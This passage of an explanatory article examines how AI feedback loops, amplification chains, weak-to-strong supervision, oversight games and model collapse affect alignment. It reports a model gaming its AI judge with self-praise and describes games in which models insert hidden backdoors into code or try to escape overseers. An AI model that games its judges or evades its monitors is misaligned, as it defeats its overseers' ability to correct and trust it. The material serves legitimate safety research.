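new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

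Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. If β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. If the model starts out answering correctly 60% of the time, it does so 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and 4% over the same rounds. The loop makes the model more consistent, whether it started out mostly right or mostly wrong.

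Now suppose the model starts at 60% accuracy on four fifths of the questions and 40% on the rest. Its overall accuracy goes from 56% to 62%, 70%, 78% and 80%, and then stays there. Someone who looked only at the average would see steady improvement and then a plateau, even though the model had gone from sometimes right to almost always wrong on a fifth of the questions. This example is invented, and a real AI judge can do better than its own first guess, because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. But it shows how experiments could find more benefit than harm even if the critics are right about amplification.

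### Changing the share of human labels

The experiments above mostly compare using only human labels with using none. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of human labels and carefully chose which examples people should label.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers in a dataset. The team trained a reward model on these labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly the model's predictions agreed with each label. GPT-4o's labels were usually right when agreement was strong, but often wrong when the predictions agreed weakly or disagreed, because those labels conflicted with the general pattern. The team automatically reversed the labels that conflicted most with the predictions and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and repeated the process.

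On Anthropic's dataset of conversations, the reward model's agreement with human preferences on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the data. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Xu and colleagues report that this matches full human annotation. Their method selects which pairs people label, and on the conversations it gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as labelling random pairs did. This implies that the random labels added only about one percentage point.

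They also ran the procedure with no human labels. The table compares this with a version in which people labelled about 1% of the full dataset in each round.

| Round | Conversations, no people | Conversations, with people | Summaries, no people | Summaries, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 82.7% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
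| 3 | 73.5% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 87.6% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 75.2% | 83.7% |

This experiment has the comparison that the self-rewarding studies lacked. Without people, accuracy stayed at about the level of the original AI labeller over five rounds, leaving a quarter of the labels wrong.

Performance plateaued because the reward model's only information about people's preferences came from GPT-4o's labels, so it could not learn where GPT-4o was wrong. The set of answers also stayed the same throughout. In a full training loop, the language model would keep generating new answers, and over-optimisation could make performance fall.

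A third version used the human labels but gave them no extra weight and did not remove doubtful AI labels. After five rounds it reached 75.8% on conversations and 76.0% on summaries, hardly better than using no human labels. The few human corrections had little effect among the many uncorrected AI labels. So we can learn very little from a developer's claim that people supply 5% of the labels unless we know which labels they are and how training uses them.

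Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model. On conversations, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of the time, so the training didn't improve it. The model trained on full human labels won 55.7% of the time, and the one trained on the targeted mixture won 58.1%. On summaries, the three figures were much closer, at 59.2%, 60.2% and 62.3%. Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels match human ones therefore seems to hold for summaries but is less certain for conversations. Xu and colleagues think their mixture beat full human labelling because it left out some noisy and biased human labels.

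Agreement of nearly 90% is well above the rate at which human annotators agree with one another about summaries, so the labels in this experiment were presumably more consistent than individual people's raw choices. With less consistent human judgements, 6% or 7% might not be enough.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

As models improve, both people and AI judges will have to assess work they could not have done themselves. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated this by having a small model supervise a larger one on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. The small model wrote example answers, and the larger model learned to imitate them. It did better than the small model but copied some of its errors.

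The small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the team used the comparisons for several rounds of DPO. This barely improved the larger model and sometimes made it worse. In one mathematics setting, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 35.2%, 34.6% and then 34.1%. DPO improved the model when the judge was perfect, so the unreliable comparisons caused the failure. The team could limit the damage by keeping the model close to its starting point, but then the model couldn't correct the errors it had copied.

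Ye and colleagues got better results from the same weak judge by using it to repair the example answers. They split the examples into halves, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the half it had not seen. The judge compared each new answer with the old one, and the team replaced up to 15% of the examples per round. They trained a new model from scratch on the improved set. Over four rounds, accuracy in the same mathematics setting was 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9%. Retraining from scratch matters, as it did for Wolf and colleagues, because a new model doesn't inherit the previous one's errors directly.

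When the team removed the judge and automatically replaced examples with new answers, performance declined in all four of their settings, even though the new answers were often better than the ones they replaced. Removing people did not cause this decline, because the judge was a small AI model. It had learned from correct answers, so it gave the loop some information about correctness that the loop otherwise lacked.

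The early objection was therefore right about some loops. Repeated training on a weak judge's preferences, or on answers that no judge had checked, made models worse, but using the same weak judge for a more limited task improved them.

Ye and colleagues also checked their method with human workers. Workers had one to two minutes to write each example answer and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer over the human one with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time.

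### Flattering the judge

A model in training can also learn to produce what its particular judge scores highly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent's actions, with an AI judge scoring the predictions. During training, a model began to add praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores went up, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

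The developers' fixes kept the AI judge but relied less on its subjective judgment. They hid the model's reasoning from the judge and marked which text was the actual prediction. For content with only one correct value, they told the judge to require an exact match, so that praise earned no reward. In another reward design, the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to what the real environment had returned.

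Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour writing in its own style, is harder to remove. In self-rewarding training the judge writes both answers, but it can still favour the one more typical of its own writing. The log-probability reward does this by design. Self-preference can also distort the tests. If the training judge and the test judge favour the same style, a model can score better just by writing in that style. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by using one company's model for labels and another's for the test. Lee and colleagues avoided it by using human judges for the test.

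These methods have changed what developers ask people to do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback has spread from choosing between two answers to scoring answers against a written rubric in fields where no program can check the result. A 2026 statistical review with the same main title treats AI labels as a cheap but biased substitute for human preferences, and describes work on correcting that bias with a limited amount of good human data.

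People can therefore supply very few labels and still have a lot of influence, if they write the criteria and revise them when they notice training going wrong. Self-praise is easy to spot by reading the output, but errors that convince both the judge and human readers would be much harder to catch.

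## Extending human judgement through chains of AI assistants

Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, keeps a person as the judge instead of replacing them with an AI, and gives them AI assistants so that they can judge questions they could not handle alone. After several rounds, AI systems do most of the thinking behind each training label, so the feedback distance is large, but Christiano argues that this need not corrupt the judgement.

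### One cycle of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person might judge badly, and waiting to see how a design works would take ten years. So the person splits the question into smaller ones, such as how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. The person gives these questions to copies of the current AI model, then weighs their answers and decides. The paper calls this step amplification, because a person with several copies should do better than one copy alone.

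Developers then train the model to predict the person's final answer directly, without splitting up the question, a step called distillation. The improved model becomes the assistant in the next cycle, so the person has better help and can reach a slightly better answer, which the model then learns. At first, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. If the person always asks three subquestions, an answer after five cycles can reflect the equivalent of 243 small questions.

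Christiano and his co-authors save the person's time by training a second model to imitate how the person picks subquestions and combines the answers. This imitator produces the training data, and the person supplies only enough examples to keep it accurate. The person has to keep supplying them because the assistants' answers change during training, and without new examples the imitator would become another frozen proxy.

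Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the hope that the resulting system will stay aligned with its user and still perform as well as the best alternatives. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as a safeguard, the person and their assistants also inspect the model whenever it changes during training.

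### Why flaws might shrink

Imitation is never perfect, so every cycle can introduce flaws. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano says he expects a corrigible system to help repair them. He defines such a system as one that helps people check whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes and stay in control of it.

If a system has a slightly distorted idea of what people want and simply pursues it, it will build successors that share the distortion. A corrigible system would try to give its successors people's actual preferences, because even a system with a rough idea of those preferences can tell that people would want the idea improved. Christiano thinks corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a wide range of starting points lead back to it. He compares corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path,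 rather than on a balance beam, where it would mean a fall.

Christiano thinks so partly because some wishes are easy to predict. A system doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to work out that someone pressing the off button wants it to stop, or that people don't want it to lie to them. More capable systems should also be better at such predictions. He contrasts this with a system that cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals. Such a system may become their opponent if its goals differ even slightly from theirs.

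If he is right, the inherited-error factor a is below 1, because the flawed system removes some of its own flaws. But a corrigible system learns what people want largely by consulting them. In a closed loop it could use only what it already knew, so the argument is weaker there.

Christiano accepts that some small changes could push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned through training could fail in unfamiliar situations. Other critics doubt there is a basin until someone works out how a system can keep its motives stable as its understanding of the world changes. They also point out that training can correct only detected departures, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a system's motives.

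### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a critique of Christiano's approach in 2018. He granted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, and asked how quickly this guarantee disappears as the imitation gets worse.

He thinks that depends on the flaw. A model that behaves exactly like a particular good person, only slightly less intelligent, would probably still be safe. But a model that people merely can't distinguish from a human could have any flaw they can't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube would not reveal the signals.

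Imperfect imitation is a more serious problem in a chain, because later models imitate groups made up of earlier imperfect imitations. Yudkowsky also doubted that a group inherits the good intentions of its members. If many good people each carry out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their good intentions can't affect the result. People who each see only one small subquestion could be in the same position.

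He contrasted amplification with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go through a similar cycle. A search procedure improves on the moves that AlphaGo's neural network suggests, and the network learns to imitate the improved moves. But the rules of Go determine who has won, which provides an external check, while amplification relies on the judgement of the people and models inside it.

Christiano replied that he wants to start with weak systems that aren't pursuing anything harmful, combine them without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He was not assuming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. Imperfect imitations would make plenty of mistakes, but these should make the system less competent, not less aligned. He agreed that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, though he expects people with enough time to reach good enough answers.

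He would have a more capable overseer examine how the weaker model reaches its decisions, to find hidden side effects. He would also look for situations where a model is especially likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

They therefore disagree mainly about what kind of error imitation introduces. If a model gets worse at arithmetic, a later model can correct it, but that repair process is itself damaged if the model becomes less inclined to accept correction.

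### How errors add up along a chain

In the simplest case, each of n links preserves the intended judgement with independent probability p, and no later link repairs a mistake. The whole chain then preserves the judgement with probability p to the power n. If p is 99%, this probability is about 90% after 10 links and 37% after 100.

Developers can make each link more reliable by asking several copies and taking a majority vote. Christiano proposed a version of this under the name reliability amplification. With three independent copies, the majority is right with probability

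3p² − 2p³

so copies that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a vote that is wrong about 0.7% of the time.

The table shows how often the judgement is preserved when each copy is 95% reliable. In the last two rows, all the copies fail together 1% of the time, and their other errors are independent.

| Method at each link | 10 links | 50 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
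| Vote of three, independent errors | 93% | 70% | 48% |
| Vote of five, independent errors | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Vote of five, some shared errors | 90% | 59% | 34% |
| Unlimited voters, some shared errors | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A majority vote of five makes even a long chain reliable if the voters' errors are independent, but adding voters hardly helps if they have a shared failure rate of only 1%. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so they probably share many failures. Voting can even lower accuracy on questions that each copy usually gets wrong, much as self-rewarding training can. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

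Using different models should reduce shared errors. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines the predictions of several weak models as they generate each piece of text, and reports that a stronger model learns significantly better from the combination. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) compares the probabilities that different models give to an output. With two models, the chance of an unsafe output is at most some multiple of the safer model's chance. The method needs only one safe model, whereas a vote needs a majority, but it may refuse to answer when the models have too little in common.

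Redundancy also requires more computation. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would leave the approach "almost totally doomed", so developers can't simply keep adding voters.

Repair helps in a different way. Suppose each link also restores a lost judgement with probability r. However long the chain becomes, the share of judgements that are intact then settles at

r / (1 − p + r)

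With p at 95% and r at 20%, accuracy settles at 80%. In the earlier error model, this makes a = p − r = 0.75 and b = 1 − p = 0.05. Without repair (r = 0), a is 0.95, which is still below 1, but new mistakes eventually push the error toward 100%.

With his ravine metaphor, Christiano in effect claims that r is high for small flaws. Yudkowsky worries about flaws that make r zero. If one link in a thousand introduces such a flaw, a chain of 100 links avoids them all about 90% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the other 10% of cases.

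### Learning from amplified answers

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, comparing a model that learned through amplification with one that learned directly from correct answers. The problems included finding where an item ends up when up to 64 items are repeatedly reshuffled in the same way, and finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points.

A hard-coded algorithm took the place of the person. To find where an item would be after 20 reshuffles, it queried the assistant for the item's position after 10, and then for where an item in that position would be after 10 more. Queries for basic facts, such as the result of one reshuffle, automatically returned the correct answer. For some problems, the algorithm also checked whether the assistant's answers were consistent, and returned a question mark if they weren't.

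The amplified model learned almost as quickly as the directly supervised one, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The stand-in for the person had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions, depending on the task, while direct supervision used tens of millions of correct answers. This fits well with the view that removing human feedback only slows alignment progress, and the experiment includes the comparison with direct supervision needed to support that claim.

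Accuracy dropped slightly at each level of difficulty, because an answer to a harder question depends on several easier answers being right. If imitation lost 1% of accuracy at every level and each question needed two correct subanswers, answers five levels up would be wrong about 27% of the time. The actual losses must have been smaller, since the model learned to solve all five problems. The model also kept revisiting the easier questions, which may have helped by giving it more chances to correct its answers.

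The experiment tested, under almost ideal conditions, whether a model can learn from a target that improves along with it. The algorithm always split the questions correctly, and the facts underlying the answers were always right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can divide up real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would divide them. The tasks also contained no value judgements, and Yudkowsky expected trouble there.

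### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a single link between a weaker judge and a stronger model. They fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for human supervisors, as in Ye and colleagues' later study. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

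They measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

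On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

Training a reward model for ChatGPT went much worse. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This was the task closest to ordinary human feedback, because the correct labels were people's preferences between answers.

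Of the supervisor's errors that the strong model would have avoided with correct labels, the student inherits about half on language tasks, about a fifth with the confidence method, and about nine tenths in reward modelling. All three fractions are below 1, which supports Christiano's side, but the error hardly shrinks in reward modelling.

The student can improve on its labels because it already knows much of what it needs from its earlier training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which the student's gain is roughly equal to its disagreement with the supervisor. A student that copied every label perfectly would copy every mistake and gain nothing. The student can therefore improve only through the inexact imitation that Yudkowsky feared, and only when it departs from its labels in the direction of the truth, which is more likely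 if it already understands the task.

Burns and colleagues found that student models do copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may be better at imitating human supervisors, mistakes included, because models read so much human writing. They also suspect that their test made it easier for the student to use what it knew, because the student's training text already contained human-level work on similar tasks, and knowledge beyond human level may be harder to draw out.

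"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested a chain in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one, with two intermediate models before the largest. This substantially improved results on chess puzzles, where a large jump in size had worked badly, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. The models it used are now several generations old, and AI agents have since worked on the weak-to-strong problem themselves.

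### Overseers that face an opponent

A student in these experiments had no reason to deceive its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a trusted AI overseer tries to catch a model that is trying to get past it. They took each model's general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and separately rated how well it oversaw and evaded in each game. If one model's general rating is 400 points higher than another's, people would be expected to prefer its answer about 91% of the time.

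In one of the games, the overseer judges a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Engels and colleagues instead used an AI judge, which didn't see the text the question was based on.

The table's last column estimates how often oversight would succeed when the target system is 400 points stronger than the first trusted overseer.

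| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after three rounds | Helps the judge, hardly affects debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
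| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps overseers, hardly affects the AI | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better because more of their changes worked, but their working changes were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of weaker attackers. In all four games, the overseer's estimated success generally fell as the target system became stronger.

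These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Defenders of amplification make a similar point when they stress that the gap between the best trusted system and the one in training can stay small. In the simplest case, where ability helps both sides equally, Engels and colleagues' equations give the chance that n equal steps all succeed as

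[1 + 10^((g/n − A) / 400)]^(−n)

Here g is the total gap in general ability, and A is the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. This is again p to the power n, except that adding steps also raises p, because each overseer faces a smaller gap. With invented values of g = 800 and A = 600, the results are:

| Steps | Each step succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
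| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are best here. Beyond four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If overseers have no advantage at equal ability (A = 0), one step is best and succeeds only about 1% of the time. Nesting therefore depends on finding tasks where overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

Engels and colleagues calculated the nested results from curves fitted to single games rather than running the chains. They assumed that the steps are independent, although a mistake by one overseer could make a mistake by the next more or less likely. They also told models to act deceptively, but models that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

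The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the whole chain, which rules out the repair that Christiano expects. If developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI, and any failure causes a permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control keeps falling. With a 1% failure rate per generation and a new generation every three months, that chance would fall to one half in about 17 years, or in about 20 months if the failure rate were 10%. The chain could last much longer if people could detect a failed generation and go back to the previous one.

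## Closed loops without new human data

Amplification and nested oversight keep a judge in every cycle, even if AI systems do most of the judging. In the simplest closed loop, nobody judges the outputs. A model writes text, developers train the next model on it, and that model writes the training data for its successor.

### Rare cases disappear first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes one way such a loop can fail, called model collapse. At first, the models lose rare cases. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

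The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers warns about an unusual drug interaction, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the warning. If that happens and each model copies its training data exactly, no later model will give the warning. Repeating this process eventually leaves only one kind of answer. Each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so the warning would end up in every answer in one run out of 1,000 and disappear from the rest.

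Shumailov and colleagues also worked out what happens when someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples drawn from the previous curve. As an invented example, suppose people's heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures ten people, fits a bell curve to their heights, draws ten new heights from that curve, and repeats the process with those heights. The table shows the typical spread (a geometric average over many runs) and the share of heights above 190 cm if the average stays at 170 cm.

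| Generation | Typical standard deviation | Share above 190 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 10.0 cm | 2.3% |
| 1 | 9.4 cm | 1.7% |
| 2 | 8.9 cm | 1.2% |
| 5 | 7.5 cm | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5.6 cm | 0.02% |
| 20 | 3.2 cm | practically none |

The spread shrinks even though each estimate of the variance is correct on average, because the errors multiply. If one generation underestimates the variance by 20% and the next overestimates it by 20%, the variance ends up at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original value. The average height also drifts, typically by about 3 cm in the first generation.

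Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size, the variance tends to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this distance grows because the distribution's mean drifts, not because its variance shrinks. But the expected distance is an average over many runs, and a few rare runs with very large variance keep pushing it up. In almost every run, the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, and it eventually settles. A typical run therefore ends in a plateau, but a useless one, because its samples are nearly identical.

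Collapse is also slow when samples are large. The typical spread halves after about 12 generations with samples of 10, about 140 with samples of 100, and almost 1,400 with samples of 1,000. But a language model has far more to learn than an average and a spread, and many of the things it learns are rare even in a huge sample.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage in the dataset, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, the model was responding to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

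They generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over unusual ones. This probably worsened the loss of rare cases. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the work, the models' error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

None of this directly measures alignment error. A loop that loses rare cases can lose rare harmful answers as easily as rare warnings. But if people have already trained a model to behave well in ordinary situations, much of the behaviour that still needs protecting is rare, such as the right response to someone in an unusual emergency. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare events often concern marginalised groups.

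### Keeping the original data

Their theorems assume that each generation trains only on its predecessor's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) restate this condition in *Author Correction* to correct a minor error in the original notation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new.

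Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. In each round, a model generated as many stories as the original collection contained. When these stories replaced the previous training data, error on held-out original stories rose each round. When they were added to the previous data, error stayed level or fell, perhaps partly because the growing collection meant more training steps. Making the replacement data larger each round slowed the rise in error but didn't prevent it.

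GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. Keeping that fixed collection in the training set protected the models. The experiment therefore supports keeping a fixed reference set, but it can't show that human data has a special stabilising effect.

Results for other kinds of model were similar, except that error still increased in image models trained on a growing collection of faces, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

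Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T examples, and each label contains random noise with variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error above the unavoidable noise is

replacement: n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When each round's data replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. When the data accumulates instead, the examples from round i make up 1/i of the data when they arrive, so their noise adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error from one round of replacement, however many rounds follow.

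The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The third column is for a training set that grows every round but comes entirely from the latest model. The last column, added for comparison, uses the standard regression formula with 10 inputs and 111 new human examples per round.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate | Add new human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
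| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.009 |

Accumulating synthetic data prevents runaway degradation, but the model never becomes better than it was in the first round, because the synthetic examples contain no information about the true relationship that the original data lacked. Performance levels off slightly below the first round, whereas new human data would have reduced the error by 99%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on the real data alone. It describes an alternative in which developers keep the real data and add only the latest model's output.

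Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight across 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The original researchers called that collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser's team said the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rely on developers deleting all their old data, which they have little reason to do. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so this isn't independent support for accumulating data. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Shumailov said ordinary users are unlikely to notice collapse because companies check for drift.

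### How much human data is enough

Two papers seem to disagree about how much human data a loop needs. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions are not enough and that loops need more than earlier work implied.

Linear regression suggests how both could be right. Suppose a fraction f of each round's labels come fresh from people and the rest come from the previous model, with the total held constant. To a good approximation, the error follows

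error next round = (1 − f)² × error + error of the first model

Without human labels, the error grows forever. With 1% human labels, it levels off at about 50 times the first model's error, which may be far too high to be useful. With 10% it levels off at about five times, and with half at 1.3 times. A short experiment would hardly detect the difference between 1% and none, because after ten rounds the error is 9.2 times the first model's with 1% human labels and 10 times with none.

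Stability depends on more than the share of human data. Under accumulation, the error stays bounded even as the human share shrinks towards zero. Tirer, cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), argues that something similar is possible in repeated Gaussian estimation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stability also depends on how good the first model is and how the training set grows.

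The source of synthetic data also matters. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes training in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. But if the teacher stays the same, there is no loop, so errors can't build up from one generation to the next. They can build up when the students' own outputs enter the training data of later models.

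### When people only choose among a model's outputs

People often influence the next training set without writing any of it, by choosing which model outputs to share or keep. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a loop with two such selections. A model's owner picks outputs for training, the public picks from the new model's outputs, and the public's choices join the data for the next round.

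Both groups choose by the rule on which reward models are usually based, where a higher rating raises an answer's odds of selection. In a large pool, one extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. An answer that starts at 10% of the pool and is rated one point above all the others reaches 23% after one selection and 94% after five.

Falahati and colleagues describe three long-run outcomes:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model eventually produces only those.
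- If some of their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public influences only which of those remain.

They also prove that when the two groups' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can preserve both groups' distinctive favourites, treat the groups symmetrically, and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on the starting model all at once. They conclude that designers have to choose which of these to give up.

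Their other results imply a narrower choice, because at least one group loses its distinctive favourites in every case they analyse. Giving up fairness or independence from the starting model wouldn't preserve them. A designer who wants to keep them would have to change the loop, for example by retaining original data, which the theory assumes will shrink to a negligible share.

The owner's advantage also depends on how the public's choices are used in later training. Suppose the owner rates answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the public rates A at 0 and B at 1. If each new round drew only on what the public had just selected, B would gain share from A every round and eventually replace it, because B's combined rating is higher. Falahati and colleagues instead assume that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection.

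People make new judgements in every round, so this loop isn't closed. It still loses variety, because selection can only promote or discard what the model already produces. Human feedback that only selects among outputs may therefore keep a model popular without preserving everything people value.

Selection can also go wrong in other ways. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding by Wei and Zhang that noisy or manipulated choices can push a loop systematically away from what users really want. The paper also allows for people's preferences to change in response to what models show them. If that happens, approval could stay high while the model moves away from what those people would once have endorsed. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's outputs, an interaction that can weaken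 or reverse the effect of well-meant choices.

### The self-evolution trilemma

In February 2026, researchers argued that a society of AI agents cannot continuously self-evolve, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at once. They called this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, safety necessarily degrades in a closed loop that keeps evolving.

Their argument starts from a reference distribution, π*, which represents the outputs that fit human values. They measure safety as the KL divergence from π* to the system's own distribution of outputs, so a larger number means less safety. Under their isolation condition, the system's next version depends only on its current version and the data it generates. Information about human standards can then reach the next version only through the current one:

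human standards → current model → synthetic data → next model

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, applies to any such chain. If I measures how much a model's parameters reveal about human standards, then

I(next model) ≤ I(current model)

Without new human data, further processing inside the loop cannot add information about what people want or recover information that earlier steps lost.

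The researchers then make a coverage argument, which resembles the explanation of model collapse. If a type of safe behaviour has probability q, a sample of N outputs misses it with probability (1 − q)^N. When it is missing, nothing in the training data maintains it. They assume that if nothing similar appears in the sample, the update reduces the behaviour's expected probability by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. If that reduction were 10% a round, a behaviour that stayed missing for 20 rounds would lose 88% of its probability.

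On this measure, safety falls whether the lost probability goes to unsafe outputs or to other safe ones, which can give odd results. Suppose people would endorse two kinds of answer equally often and never endorse a third, harmful kind. A model that gives the harmful answer half the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two has a divergence of 0.69. A model that never gives the harmful answer, but gives one acceptable kind 99% of the time and the other 1%, has a divergence of 1.61. The harmless model is less safe by this definition, although most people would prefer it.

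### What the proof leaves open

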